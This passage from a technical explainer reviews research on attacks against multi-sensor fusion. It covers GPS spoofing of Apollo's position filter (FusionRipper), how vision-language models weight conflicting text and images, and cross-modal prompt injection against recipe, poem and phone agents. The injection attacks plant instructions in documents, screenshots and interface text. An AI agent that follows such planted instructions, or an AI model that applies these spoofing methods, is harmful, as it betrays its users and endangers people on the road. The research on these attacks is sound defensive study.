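| 5 cm | 0.20 | 21.9 cm | 4.4 cm |
| 10 cm | 0.50 | 27.7 cm | 13.9 cm |
| 20 cm | 0.80 | 43.8 cm | 35.1 cm |
| 40 cm | 0.94 | 80.8 cm | 76.1 cm |

When the prediction becomes four times as uncertain, going from 5 to 20 centimeters, the largest possible shift becomes eight times as big.

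The false reading can also make the filter reject the next true one. In the 20-centimeter row, the estimate moves by 35 centimeters and its standard deviation falls to about 9, because the filter lowers it after every accepted reading, true or false. Suppose the laser scanner then recovers and reports the true position with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. The test now accepts a gap of up to about 26 centimeters, but the true reading is 35 away, so the filter rejects it as an outlier.

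### How false GPS readings took over

Shen and colleagues looked for this effect in the fusion software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which was already running taxi services. The software used a Kalman filter, as did 14 of the 18 recent papers on vehicle positioning they surveyed from leading robotics conferences. The software's reported error was 5.4 centimeters, the lowest in that group.

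Apollo relied entirely on its position estimate to keep the car in its lane. The cameras and scanners that detect obstacles did not check lane position. If the estimate drifts right, the car steers left to compensate and leaves the center of the lane. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 meters takes the car off the road, and one of about 2.4 meters puts it in the oncoming lane.

Shen and colleagues first searched exhaustively for the most damaging false GPS readings over ten-second windows. With simulated data free of sensor noise, the worst error was under 8 centimeters. With data from a real four-minute drive in California, even the worst false readings produced an error of less than 0.9 meters in 76 percent of the windows. Fusion protected the car most of the time because laser readings arrived five times as often as GPS readings and kept correcting the estimate. But in 14 percent of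 the windows, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 meters. The filter had started rejecting the laser readings as outliers, which the researchers call the *take-over effect*.

They then derived four conditions from the filter's equations that might explain the take-overs, and checked which ones were present in real cases. The strongest were the filter's own uncertainty at the start and the uncertainty that the laser system reported, with odds ratios of about 21 and 12. The odds ratio was about 6 for the gap between the laser position and the filter's estimate, and about 2 for the motion readings. The two main factors correlated only moderately with take-overs, at 0.42 and 0.44, so uncertainty made a take-over more likely but didn't guarantee it.

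*FusionRipper*, an attack based on this finding, waits for signs that the filter has become uncertain and then exploits the weakness. It was tested on six recorded drives, with up to two minutes per attempt. With the best settings for each drive, at least 97 percent of attempts on every drive produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and over 91 percent produced one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane.

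Those figures use settings picked with hindsight, which a real attacker wouldn't have. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings on some drives and tested them on another, the success rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 percent. They also inserted the false positions into recorded data rather than broadcasting false signals to a real car. Five of the six drives lacked the map that the laser system needed, so the researchers used perfect laser positions with a typical stated uncertainty instead. The perfect positions probably made the attack harder, since laser errors help it.

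Shen (2021) reported that the team had contacted 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. Of these, 17 had started investigating and one was working on a fix. The team could not tell whether companies such as Waymo were vulnerable, because their software isn't public.

Shen and colleagues found that the car's motion mattered little, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that the filter's weight on GPS rises as the car accelerates. In simulations without sensor noise, the same false readings caused larger errors at higher speeds and accelerations. The filter's uncertainty can therefore come from ordinary driving as well as from noisy sensors, which makes the periods when it is vulnerable to spoofing easier to predict.

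Zhang and colleagues also ran FusionRipper again on Apollo's software, with added errors to imitate real conditions:

| Test | Error large enough to leave the road | Error large enough to enter the oncoming lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen on other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random false readings, one drive | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| FusionRipper, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 59.5% | 45.5% |
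| Attack timed to the car's motion, by Zhang and colleagues | 82.0% | 73.5% |

The rates depend on the test setup. Shen and colleagues had tripled the normal errors and reported rates of 84.3 and 74.2 percent for FusionRipper, well above those in the rerun. Both teams still found the same weakness far more often than chance would explain. Zhang and colleagues also made a real vehicle hit a curb, although its top speed was 4.5 meters per second and they injected the false positions into its software. According to their paper, Apollo used this fusion module in versions 2.0 through 10.0.

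### A forged signal can be precise

The filter applied its formula correctly in these attacks. When the laser scanner's position estimate is uncertain and the GPS estimate is not, GPS should get more weight, as long as its errors are random and average out to zero. The variance R measures only how widely GPS readings scatter (their precision), so it can't show whether someone has shifted them all in the same direction. Shen and colleagues assumed that the spoofed signal would have the same uncertainty as a normal one, so it also got a normal weight. The laser system lost influence because its uncertainty was high and correctly reported.

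A designer could try to include the risk of an attack in the GPS variance. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker has shifted the GPS position by 2.4 meters. The average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.4² = 0.0676 square meters, equivalent to a standard deviation of 26 centimeters. The most that one GPS reading can shift the estimate then falls from 4.4 to 1.9 centimeters if the prediction's standard deviation is 5 centimeters, but only from 35 to 24 centimeters if it is 20 centimeters. The larger variance gives less protection when the prediction is uncertain because the car then has little besides GPS to rely on. The 1 percent, like the 10 percent in the supplier example, can't come from measurements of noise.

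An AI agent that weights its channels by clarity has the same problem. Suppose a screenshot is blurred and the page's code contains clear but false text. The agent favors the code when the screenshot is least useful for checking it. If the agent then stores the false text as an established fact, a clear screenshot taken later may look like the outlier.

### Finding the odd channel out

A different approach is to find the channel that is inconsistent with the others and leave it out. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to do this. They first tested ordinary fusion networks that detected cars using a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. They altered one input at a time, making small changes calculated to cause as much error as possible.

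The ordinary network performed badly when one input was attacked, even though the other two were intact. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding cars correctly, fell from 93.5 to between 1.6 and 14.3, depending on which input was attacked. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks worked no better.

Their defense adds an "odd-one-out" network, which compares the features extracted from all the inputs. With three inputs, it produces four probabilities: one for each input being the inconsistent one, and one for all of them being clean. The system also has four ways of combining the inputs, three of which leave out one input each while the fourth uses everything. It weights these four results by the four probabilities:

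output = o₁ × (result without input 1) + o₂ × (result without input 2) + o₃ × (result without input 3) + o₄ × (result with all inputs)

In training, the researchers attack each input in turn and teach the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked one. An input's weight therefore depends on whether it agrees with the others, and low noise alone isn't enough to give it a high weight.

| Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | System told which input to ignore |
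| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Laser depth map | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Depth map from two cameras | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

These results are strong because the attacks used full knowledge of the defense, and performance on clean data dropped by about three points. But the method depends on the inputs overlapping. On the driving data, the network identified the attacked input between 93.5 and 98.2 percent of the time. On kitchen videos, where picture, motion and sound have less in common, it did so between 73.4 and 88.6 percent of the time, and it recognized untouched inputs as clean only 66.8 percent of the time.

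The defense assumes at least three inputs and only one attacked source, and Yang and colleagues left attacks on several inputs to future work. Their driving data doesn't provide three fully separate sources, since the camera image and one of the depth maps both come from cameras. They altered each input digitally, but a physical change to what the cameras see could affect both the image and that depth map. The laser scanner might then appear to be the attacked source because it would disagree with the other two inputs.

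### One object that misleads two sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can mislead different kinds of sensors at once. They attacked obstacle detection, where the usual argument for combining sensors is that at least one will still be correct. A sticker changes how an object looks in a camera image but hardly affects a laser scan. An object's shape affects both, so they used an optimization program to design altered shapes for ordinary objects such as traffic cones.

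The tests used driving data from 100 scenes and covered three types of object, run against the fusion software in Apollo and in Autoware, another open-source system. The software failed to detect the altered objects more than 91 percent of the time. A real laser scanner missed a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene, both sensors missed it at 85 to 90 percent of positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

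In the main attack, the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's software. Objects designed to fool one fusion system still worked against another about 75 percent of the time, so keeping the software secret offers only limited protection.

GPS spoofing creates a conflict that the filter resolves badly, while an object like this may create no conflict, because the camera and the scanner both report an empty road. This is a common-mode failure, like the frozen vanes on the A320, but a deliberate one. A better weighting formula wouldn't help, because any weighted average of two matching wrong answers is also wrong. If the car also had a working radar that detected the cone, an odd-one-out network might reject the radar.

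### What newer work has changed

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the problem to cameras and radar in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, which tested five systems that combine the two. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image severely reduced performance, while attacks on the radar usually had little effect. They attribute the difference to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera and to the filtering that designers apply to sparse radar data. A system that depends mostly on one sensor gains little protection from a second. The study attacked only one sensor at a time and did not try to produce any particular false result, so a coordinated attack could be worse.

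Laser positioning can also be attacked. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the position estimate by injecting false points into a laser scan. It also describes a defense that compares the laser position with the motion sensors and switches to the motion sensors when the two disagree. The defense detected the errors with over 90 percent accuracy. The switch can only be temporary, because error in the motion sensors' estimate builds up over time.

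In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. They found that few studies had tested the fusion stage, real-world testing was limited, and defenses rarely check whether the sensors are consistent with each other. An earlier review, also titled *SoK* (2025), reports that fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder, but that adaptive attacks can still bias the combined result.

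Some researchers have developed *certified* defenses, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the system's answer. *MMCert* (2024) describes itself as the first such defense for models with several modalities, and it performed much better than an existing method designed for one modality. The 2025 review reports that researchers have also applied certification to the fusion of cameras and laser scanners. As with a vote among sensors, the guarantee holds only while the attack stays within the limit, and an attacker who replaces a whole channel may exceed it.

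Other defenses check the position estimate against a source outside the filter. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used camera-based lane detection to find and correct the kind of sideways errors FusionRipper causes. The 2020 paper had suggested this defense but warned that attackers can fool lane detection too. It also pointed out that detecting an attack isn't enough, because a car that can no longer determine its position may have to stop in the middle of a highway.

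Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, trained a vision-language model to describe what the car is doing, such as turning right, from its front camera and motion sensors. The system raises an alarm if the satellite positions imply something different. On drives in Alabama with simulated spoofing, it detected every false turn and every false movement of a stopped car, and 88 to 93 percent of cases in which the reported position froze. Its F1 score was 94 to 95 percent, compared with 23 to 32 percent for models without this training. But the system isn't designed to detect gradual drift within a lane, which is how FusionRipper's errors begin, because a car drifting sideways still appears to be driving straight ahead.

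Authenticating the satellite signal addresses the forgery more directly. Europe's Galileo system now offers cryptographic authentication, and GPS has a protocol for this. According to Aldeen and colleagues, most self-driving vehicles on the road have older receivers that can't use either. A receiver that checks authentication would reject a fabricated signal, however precise, but Shen and colleagues note that an attacker could still record genuine signals and replay them.

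## How vision-language models settle a conflict between text and image

A vision-language model (VLM) learns how to handle conflicts between text and image during training, so researchers have to infer its method from its answers, whereas engineers choose a self-driving car's weighting formula and can inspect it for weaknesses. In recent experiments, several small VLMs behaved roughly as if they added up the evidence from text and image, with a fixed weight on each. This helps explain why false text often overrides a readable image. It also makes these models easy to exploit, because a channel adds more to the sum the more clearly it supports an answer, so an attacker can sway the model by stating a false answer clearly.

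### How people combine their senses

The experiments borrow their method from psychology. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, Ernst and Banks (2002) measured how much people's judgments of height varied when they used only sight or only touch. From this they predicted the judgments people would make with both senses, weighting each sense by its inverse variance, as a Kalman filter does. The predictions closely matched people's actual judgments. Psychologists once thought that one sense simply dominates when two disagree, as vision seems to when a ventriloquist's voice appears to come from the puppet. On Ernst and Banks's more general account, vision often dominates because it is often more precise, and touch gains influence when vision is poor.

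This kind of weighting assumes that both senses are reporting on the same thing. A voice on the left and a moving mouth on the right may belong to two people, and averaging their positions would put the speaker where nobody is standing. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, modeled how people judge whether two signals belong together. Nineteen people saw a brief flash and heard a brief sound at the same moment, each from one of five positions, and reported where each had come from. The model compares two explanations, that one source produced both signals or that two sources did:

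odds of one source = prior odds of one source × (probability of the signals if there is one source / probability if there are two)

If both signals come from one source, the best estimate of its position combines them, but if they come from two, each signal is evidence only about its own source. The model averages these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each explanation. With four fitted parameters, it accounted for 97 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 56 percent for a model that always combines the signals.

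The fitted prior probability of a single source averaged 0.28. With the average fitted values and a flash straight ahead, the formula gives a 39 percent probability of one source if the sound also seems to come from straight ahead, 31 percent if it seems to come from 10 degrees to the side, and 14 percent at 20 degrees. The flash therefore loses its influence gradually as the gap widens. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, describes the same gradual change across studies of people and other primates.

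An agent has to make a similar judgment. If a web page updates after the agent takes a screenshot but before it reads the code, the two channels describe different moments and both may be right. A second screenshot would usually settle that. But if the channels do contradict each other, the agent often can't average them the way people average positions. Averaging the account numbers 4417 and 9052 gives 6734.5, which isn't a valid account number. The agent has to pick an answer or decline to, so it has to use the evidence to update the probability of each answer.

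### A weighted sum of evidence

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) adapts this approach to VLMs. It uses 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that support different answers. In one, the model must give an invoice number, which is 100001 in the scanned image and 52479 in the passage. Others are about everyday photographs or street scenes. The experiment measures only which answer the model favors, so neither counts as correct.

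Researchers tested four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They blurred each image at six levels, including none, and replaced between 0 and 100 percent of the words in each passage with random ones, also at six levels, which gave 36 combinations per question. As one channel got worse, the models shifted gradually toward the other, at a rate that depended on the material. Slight blur was enough to move Qwen3.5 from the image to the text on scanned documents, where blur makes small print unreadable, but not on photographs.

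To explain these shifts, Barua and colleagues used *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, odds of 10 to 1 have 2.3, and odds of 100 to 1 have 4.6. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the method from the supplier example becomes a sum:

s = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| s | Log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer when the model has both channels. Above 0, the model favors the text. |
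| π₀ | The same log-odds when the model has only the question, with no text or image |
| e_T | Text evidence: how far the passage alone moves the log-odds from π₀ |
| e_V | Image evidence: how far the image alone moves the log-odds from π₀, usually a negative number because it favors the image's answer |
| β_T, β_V | The weights on text and image evidence, which the researchers estimate once for each model and set of questions |

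If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' theorem for two conditionally independent reports. The "bias" in the paper's title means weights other than 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has to say which account an invoice names. The image shows 4417, but the text layer contains 9052. The weights are 0.5 for text and 0.75 for images, and π₀ is 0.2.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Text evidence | Image evidence | s | Probability of answering 9052 |
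| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both channels clear | 5 | −3 | 2.5 − 2.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 | 61% |
| Text scrambled | 1 | −3 | 0.5 − 2.25 + 0.2 = −1.55 | 18% |
| Image blurred | 5 | −1 | 2.5 − 0.75 + 0.2 = 1.95 | 88% |
| Text more explicit | 8 | −3 | 4 − 2.25 + 0.2 = 1.95 | 88% |

In the first row, the model follows the text even though it gives images more weight, because the text evidence is stronger. The last two rows give the same result, so in this example blurring the image and writing the false number more explicitly work equally well for someone who wants the model to answer 9052.

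Barua and colleagues tested the formula by estimating the weights using only combinations with at most one degraded channel, then predicting the answers to new questions in which both channels were degraded. The table shows R², the share of the variation in s that each rule accounted for.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow whichever channel is more confident alone | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
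| Add the evidence without weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

For the invented invoice, when both channels are clear, the first rule would give 9052 a probability of over 99 percent and the second would give it 90 percent, compared with 61 percent for the weighted sum.

More complicated rules hardly helped. Letting the effect of the text depend on the image improved the average R² by at most 0.001. When Barua and colleagues instead blacked out parts of the images and made the passages vaguer, the original weights predicted almost as well as weights fitted to the new kinds of damage.

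This is good evidence that these models blend the two channels instead of picking one, but it comes from small models. Versions of three of them with up to 12 billion parameters gave similar results, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87, but the study included no leading commercial models. It also measured the probability each model assigned to two fixed answers, whereas an agent usually reasons before it acts. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, the choice matched the sign of s in 75 to 82 percent of the cases where the model chose consistently. It matched more often when s was far from zero.

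### Why text often wins

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to follow text over a conflicting image "blind faith in text". The researchers asked ten VLMs, all since superseded, questions about images. They accompanied each image with a description that was true, false or irrelevant, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. With false descriptions of everyday photographs, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 79 to 29 percent, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 86 to 51 percent. Claude Sonnet's hardly changed, going from 67 to 68 percent. Deng and colleagues suggest that the tendency comes from training, because most VLMs are built on language models that have learned from far more text than images.

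A model may follow text because it gives text more weight or because the text supplies more evidence, and the weighted sum separates these two reasons. Barua and colleagues found that undamaged text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as undamaged images, on average, for every model and set of questions. This makes sense because a passage can state the answer outright, while the model has to find it in an image. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text only 56 to 68 percent of the weight they gave images. On street scenes, Qwen3.5 gave text about two-thirds of the weight it gave images, but the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong, so text still contributed almost twice as much.

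"Blind faith" is therefore a misleading description of these two models. But the two explanations are compatible, since training mostly on text could be why a model gets more evidence from a sentence than from a picture. The size of the text's advantage also depends on the passages, which other language models wrote to support the wrong answer, as an attacker would.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, varied how hard each channel was to interpret instead of damaging it. An easy text says that a square is blue, while a hard one says that it has the same color as a morpho butterfly's wings. An easy image shows one large red square, and a hard one shows a small, partly hidden square among many other shapes. For each channel alone, they measured the entropy H of the model's answer, which is higher when the model is less certain, and compared the two:

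relative uncertainty = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

As relative uncertainty rose, meaning the text became harder relative to the image, all six models followed the text less often. The models differed in their *balance point*, the value at which they followed each channel half the time. Suppose the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, which gives a relative uncertainty of −1. A model with a balance point of −1 would follow each channel equally often here, even though the text is much easier for it, so it has a built-in preference for images. The Qwen models' balance points were negative, while the LLaVA models' were near or above zero. Near the balance point, a model's leading answer switched back and forth between the text's answer and the image's answer from one layer of the network to the next.

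A model can be good at reading an image and still abandon it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on images with increasing blur, first alone and then with text that contradicted them:

| Image | Correct with the image alone | Image's answer when text contradicts it | Text's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
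| Moderate blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Heavy blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

Moderate blur lowered the model's score by only 8 points when it had just the image, but by 33 points when it also had contradictory text. A weighted sum of the evidence from image and text would produce this pattern. Weak visual evidence for the right answer is enough when the model has only the image, but it is outweighed once the text supports another answer. Testing each channel separately therefore reveals little about how a model will behave when the channels conflict.

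Deng and colleagues ran one test that resembles a real attack. Phishing sites imitate a company's website and sometimes put a different brand name in the page's code to avoid detection. The models had to identify the brand from a screenshot, with or without the misleading code. With the code present, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87 to 41 percent, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 89 percent. Qwen2-VL-7B had done badly with false descriptions of photographs but fell only from 90 to 86 percent here, so a model's resistance to misleading text on one kind of material does not reliably predict its resistance on another.

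### Input order can reverse the answer

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) found in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* that whether the image or the text comes first often affects how a model settles a conflict between them, which it wouldn't if the model weighed only the evidence. They gave 13 models two passages that contradicted both each other and what the model had learned in training. One passage was ordinary text and the other was a picture of text. They swapped which passage was the picture and averaged the results, so that the passages' content couldn't explain a preference for one form.

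They measured each model's preference with a score from −100 to 100:

score = 100 × (rate of following the picture − rate of following the text) / (sum of the two rates)

| Model | Picture first | Text first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 |

These scores are from one of two datasets. Changing the order reversed the preference of 8 of the 13 models on this dataset and 6 of the 13 on the other. In the results above, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favored whichever passage came second. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the picture in both orders, and Deng and colleagues found that another model, Phi3.5, relied more on text when the text came first.

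Preparing the images differently also reversed Qwen2.5-VL's preference. When Lee and colleagues resized and divided images the way the LLaVA models do, the model went from slightly favoring images to clearly favoring text, with no change to its training. They conclude that modality preference is better understood as a product of the test setup than as a fixed property of the model.

Barua and colleagues always put the image before the text, so their weights may partly reflect that order, which limits how far the weighted sum applies. The weights were stable across different kinds of damage, but an agent's software may arrange its inputs differently from one task to the next. A developer can check for this by running the same question in both orders. If the answer changes, the order decided it, and the agent shouldn't act on it without another source.

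### Models rarely mention the conflict

An agent that notices a contradiction can tell its user instead of choosing. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models do this, using 8,000 combinations of an image, a sound and a text that each support a different answer. A photograph might show one animal, a recording contain a second, and a sentence name a third. In some versions, the image was a picture of a written statement, or the sound was a spoken statement. The models had no reason to trust one source over another, so the right response was to point out the conflict.

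The five models seldom did. They reported conflicts most often when all three sources were statements, but even then the rates were mostly low:

| Model | Reported the conflict when all three sources were statements |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.5% |

The rate was below 10 percent in most of the other tests. The models usually gave the image's answer without mentioning the other answers. Following the image was the most common response in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and source type, so preference for text is far from universal. Most models followed photographs more than pictures of statements, but spoken statements influenced them more than recordings of real sounds did.

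The questions were open-ended and didn't ask whether the sources agreed, so a model that didn't mention the conflict may still have detected it. A developer could ask about conflicts directly, but a user who doesn't suspect a problem won't, and will receive one account number with no sign that the invoice contained two.

Piao and colleagues also tried to reduce the preference for images by changing how Gemma 4 picks each word. Their method, *contrastive decoding*, scores the possible next words twice, once with all the inputs and once with only the sound and the question. It then combines the scores:

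new score = 1.5 × score with sound only − 0.5 × score with everything

One method penalizes words that the image or the text makes more likely. When all three sources were statements, reports of a conflict rose from 7.2 to 38.6 percent, and image-based answers fell from 74.9 to 38.8 percent. But text-based answers also became more common in every condition, by up to 13.5 percentage points. The method needs an extra pass through the model for each word, and most conflicts still went unreported.

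### Steering a model toward one channel

A developer who already knows which channel should win can tell the model, but this works unevenly. Deng and colleagues found that asking Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only reduced its text preference from 16.8 to 14.2 percent. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to consider both sources together, its score with the picture first moved from 2, which is almost balanced, to 71 in favor of the picture. In tests by Pan and colleagues, an instruction to follow the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's share of image-based answers from 47 to 61 percent, which is useful but far from reliable.

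Further training can help a model resist false text, but it can also make the model use true text less. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that included true, false and irrelevant text. Its accuracy with false text rose from 29 to 71 percent, while its accuracy with true text fell from 92 to 88 percent.

Pan and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations as it ran. A VLM contains many *attention heads*, components that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. Pan and colleagues looked for *arbitration heads*, the ones that most influence which channel the answer follows. They ran the model on the same question with only the image, with only the text, and with both. They then repeated the run with both, but replaced one head's output with its output from the image-only run and measured how far the answer moved toward the image's.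 They did the same with the head's text-only output. A head scored highly only if each replacement moved the answer toward that of the matching channel.

Ten example questions were enough to rank over 1,000 heads, and Pan and colleagues used the top 30. During normal operation, each head gives every piece of the input a score, then converts the scores into shares of its attention. The steering method changes the scores before this conversion:

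trusted channel: new score = old score + α × c

other channel: new score = old score − α × c

Here c is the head's influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and α, which was 30 in the main tests, sets the strength. Because the conversion is exponential, the most influential head gives almost no weight to the other channel, but the rest of the network can still use that channel.

The table shows the results on one set of conflicting questions.

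| Model | Image's answer, before and after steering to the image | Image alone | Text's answer, before and after steering to the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% → 79.5% | 85.4% | 42.2% → 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% → 59.8% | 84.4% | 55.3% → 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5% → 61.0% | 86.8% | 54.6% → 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% → 51.7% | 82.5% | 56.8% → 86.0% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, steering 30 random attention heads toward the image had almost no effect, and steering every head did slightly worse than steering the chosen 30. Steering the same chosen heads also worked on three other sets of conflicting questions. This is strong evidence that a small part of each network strongly influences which channel the model follows.

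However, steering was worse than deleting the text at getting the image's answer, by 6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 25 to 31 points for the others. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using only the trusted channel is a strong alternative when the channels conflict, but they keep both because text usually helps when it agrees with the image. With matching text, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 85 to 95 percent.

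They therefore also tested a version that steers only when it detects a conflict. This version runs the model on each channel separately, compares the likely answers, and steers harder the less similar they are. When conflicts were rare, it kept most of the benefit of having both channels, and it held up better than the unsteered model as conflicts became more common. An agent could use the same comparison to decide when to stop and ask its user, which would help with the unreported conflicts that Piao and colleagues found. The comparison wouldn't detect a forgery that appears in both channels.

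Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer using a commercial model through its public interface usually doesn't have. And the developer still has to make the hardest decision, which is choosing the trusted channel in advance.

### Clear text can be false

These experiments mostly vary how clear a channel is, by blurring images, scrambling words or making a description harder to interpret. They don't vary who wrote the text or whether its author had a reason to lie. Even the phishing test only adds a false brand name to the code, without telling the model anything about the author. So the results show that VLMs can respond sensibly when a channel is degraded, but they don't show that VLMs can recognize when someone has attacked it.

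The weighted sum puts no limit on how far text can shift the log-odds, whereas the 10 to 1 ceiling in the supplier example limits the shift to 2.3. With a weight of 0.5, text evidence of 5 adds 2.5 to the log-odds, evidence of 8 adds 4, and evidence of 12 adds 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400. An attacker can therefore overcome a lower weight on text by writing more explicitly.

The four models that Barua and colleagues tested showed little sign of such a limit. The researchers also tried predicting the answers with a random forest, which could have detected the effect of evidence leveling off as the evidence became stronger, but it improved the average R² by at most 0.015. The models might behave differently if they knew that a passage came from a stranger, but the study didn't test this.

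An attacker can also exploit a model's known preference by putting the false account number in the text layer if the model favors text, or on the visible page if it favors images. Lee and colleagues found that coloring or highlighting only the part of a picture that contained the answer shifted the model's preference far more than changing the color of the whole picture. An attacker who designs an invoice could therefore try to shift the preference by printing the account number in red.

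Steering by modality doesn't solve this, because the invoice's image and text layer have the same author. A rule that favors images would also discount the supplier's entry in the payer's own accounts, which is text too. In principle, a developer could apply the steering formula to everything from the accounts, whether text or image. But Pan and colleagues chose their attention heads by comparing images with text, and those heads may have little influence over a conflict between two pieces of text.

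## Injected instructions that appear in two channels at once

In the experiments on vision-language models, text and image contradicted each other, but an attacker who can write to both channels can make them agree, leaving no conflict for the agent to notice. In one test on a phone agent, an instruction planted in both the screenshot and the interface's text succeeded in 85 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent for the text alone and 28 percent for the screenshot alone. The gap between 69 and 85 percent could arise because the agent counts one author's message as two pieces of evidence. The 69 percent arises because the agent follows instructions in material it was only supposed to read.

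### An altered image combined with planted text

In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) introduced CrossInject, an attack that manipulates images and text together. They tried it on two agents, one that writes recipes from photographs of ingredients and one that writes poems about landscapes. Both agents also read outside documents and web pages. The attack tries to make the agents do an unrelated job, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

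CrossInject has three parts. The attacker places a plain instruction in a document or web page, slightly alters the photograph so that the model processes it more like a picture of the attacker's task, and adds text to the user's prompt that makes the model more likely to comply. The table shows how much each part contributed when the instruction was in a document and the job was to judge sentences. The rates are averages over the two agents, each running on two models.

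| Parts of the attack | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction in the document only | 49% |
| Instruction and altered prompt | 72% |
| Instruction and altered image | 71% |
| All three | 90% |

Replacing the calculated changes to the image with random noise did not make the attack more successful than text alone. An older attack that relied only on the image failed in every test, so the altered image helped only when the model could also read the instruction as text.

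These averages roughly fit the weighted sum of evidence that Barua and colleagues found in small models. The altered prompt adds 0.97 to the log-odds of success, and the altered image adds 0.94. Adding both to the starting value predicts a success rate of 87 percent, close to the observed 90. The match is only suggestive, because a success rate across many runs is not the same as a model's confidence in one answer.

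Wang and colleagues report that their attack, CrossInject, improves on other attacks by at least 26.4 percent. Their detailed results show that this figure is an average in percentage points for instructions planted on web pages, not a minimum. Compared with the best alternative in each of the 16 main tests, CrossInject's advantage ranged from 2.6 to 67.7 points and averaged about 19. The gains were much larger for judging sentences than for editing text.

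In another test, a small robot vehicle had instructions to obey traffic rules. A malicious text command alone made it ignore a stop sign in 4 out of 10 runs. Altering the sign as well raised this to 9 out of 10.

The study's evidence about agents in use is limited because its models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision, date from 2024, and its attacker also changes the user's own prompt, which someone who only writes a web page can't do. The experiment also never compares an attack through two channels with a doubled attack through one, so the gain could come from the greater amount of attack content rather than from agreement between image and text.

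### The same instruction on the screen and in the interface text

In *MobileInject*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility on phones. An agent that operates a phone usually receives a screenshot and a structured text description of the interface, such as the *accessibility tree*, which lists buttons and text for screen readers and other assistive software. The researchers compared how agents behaved when an attacker's instruction appeared in the screenshot, in the interface text, or in both.

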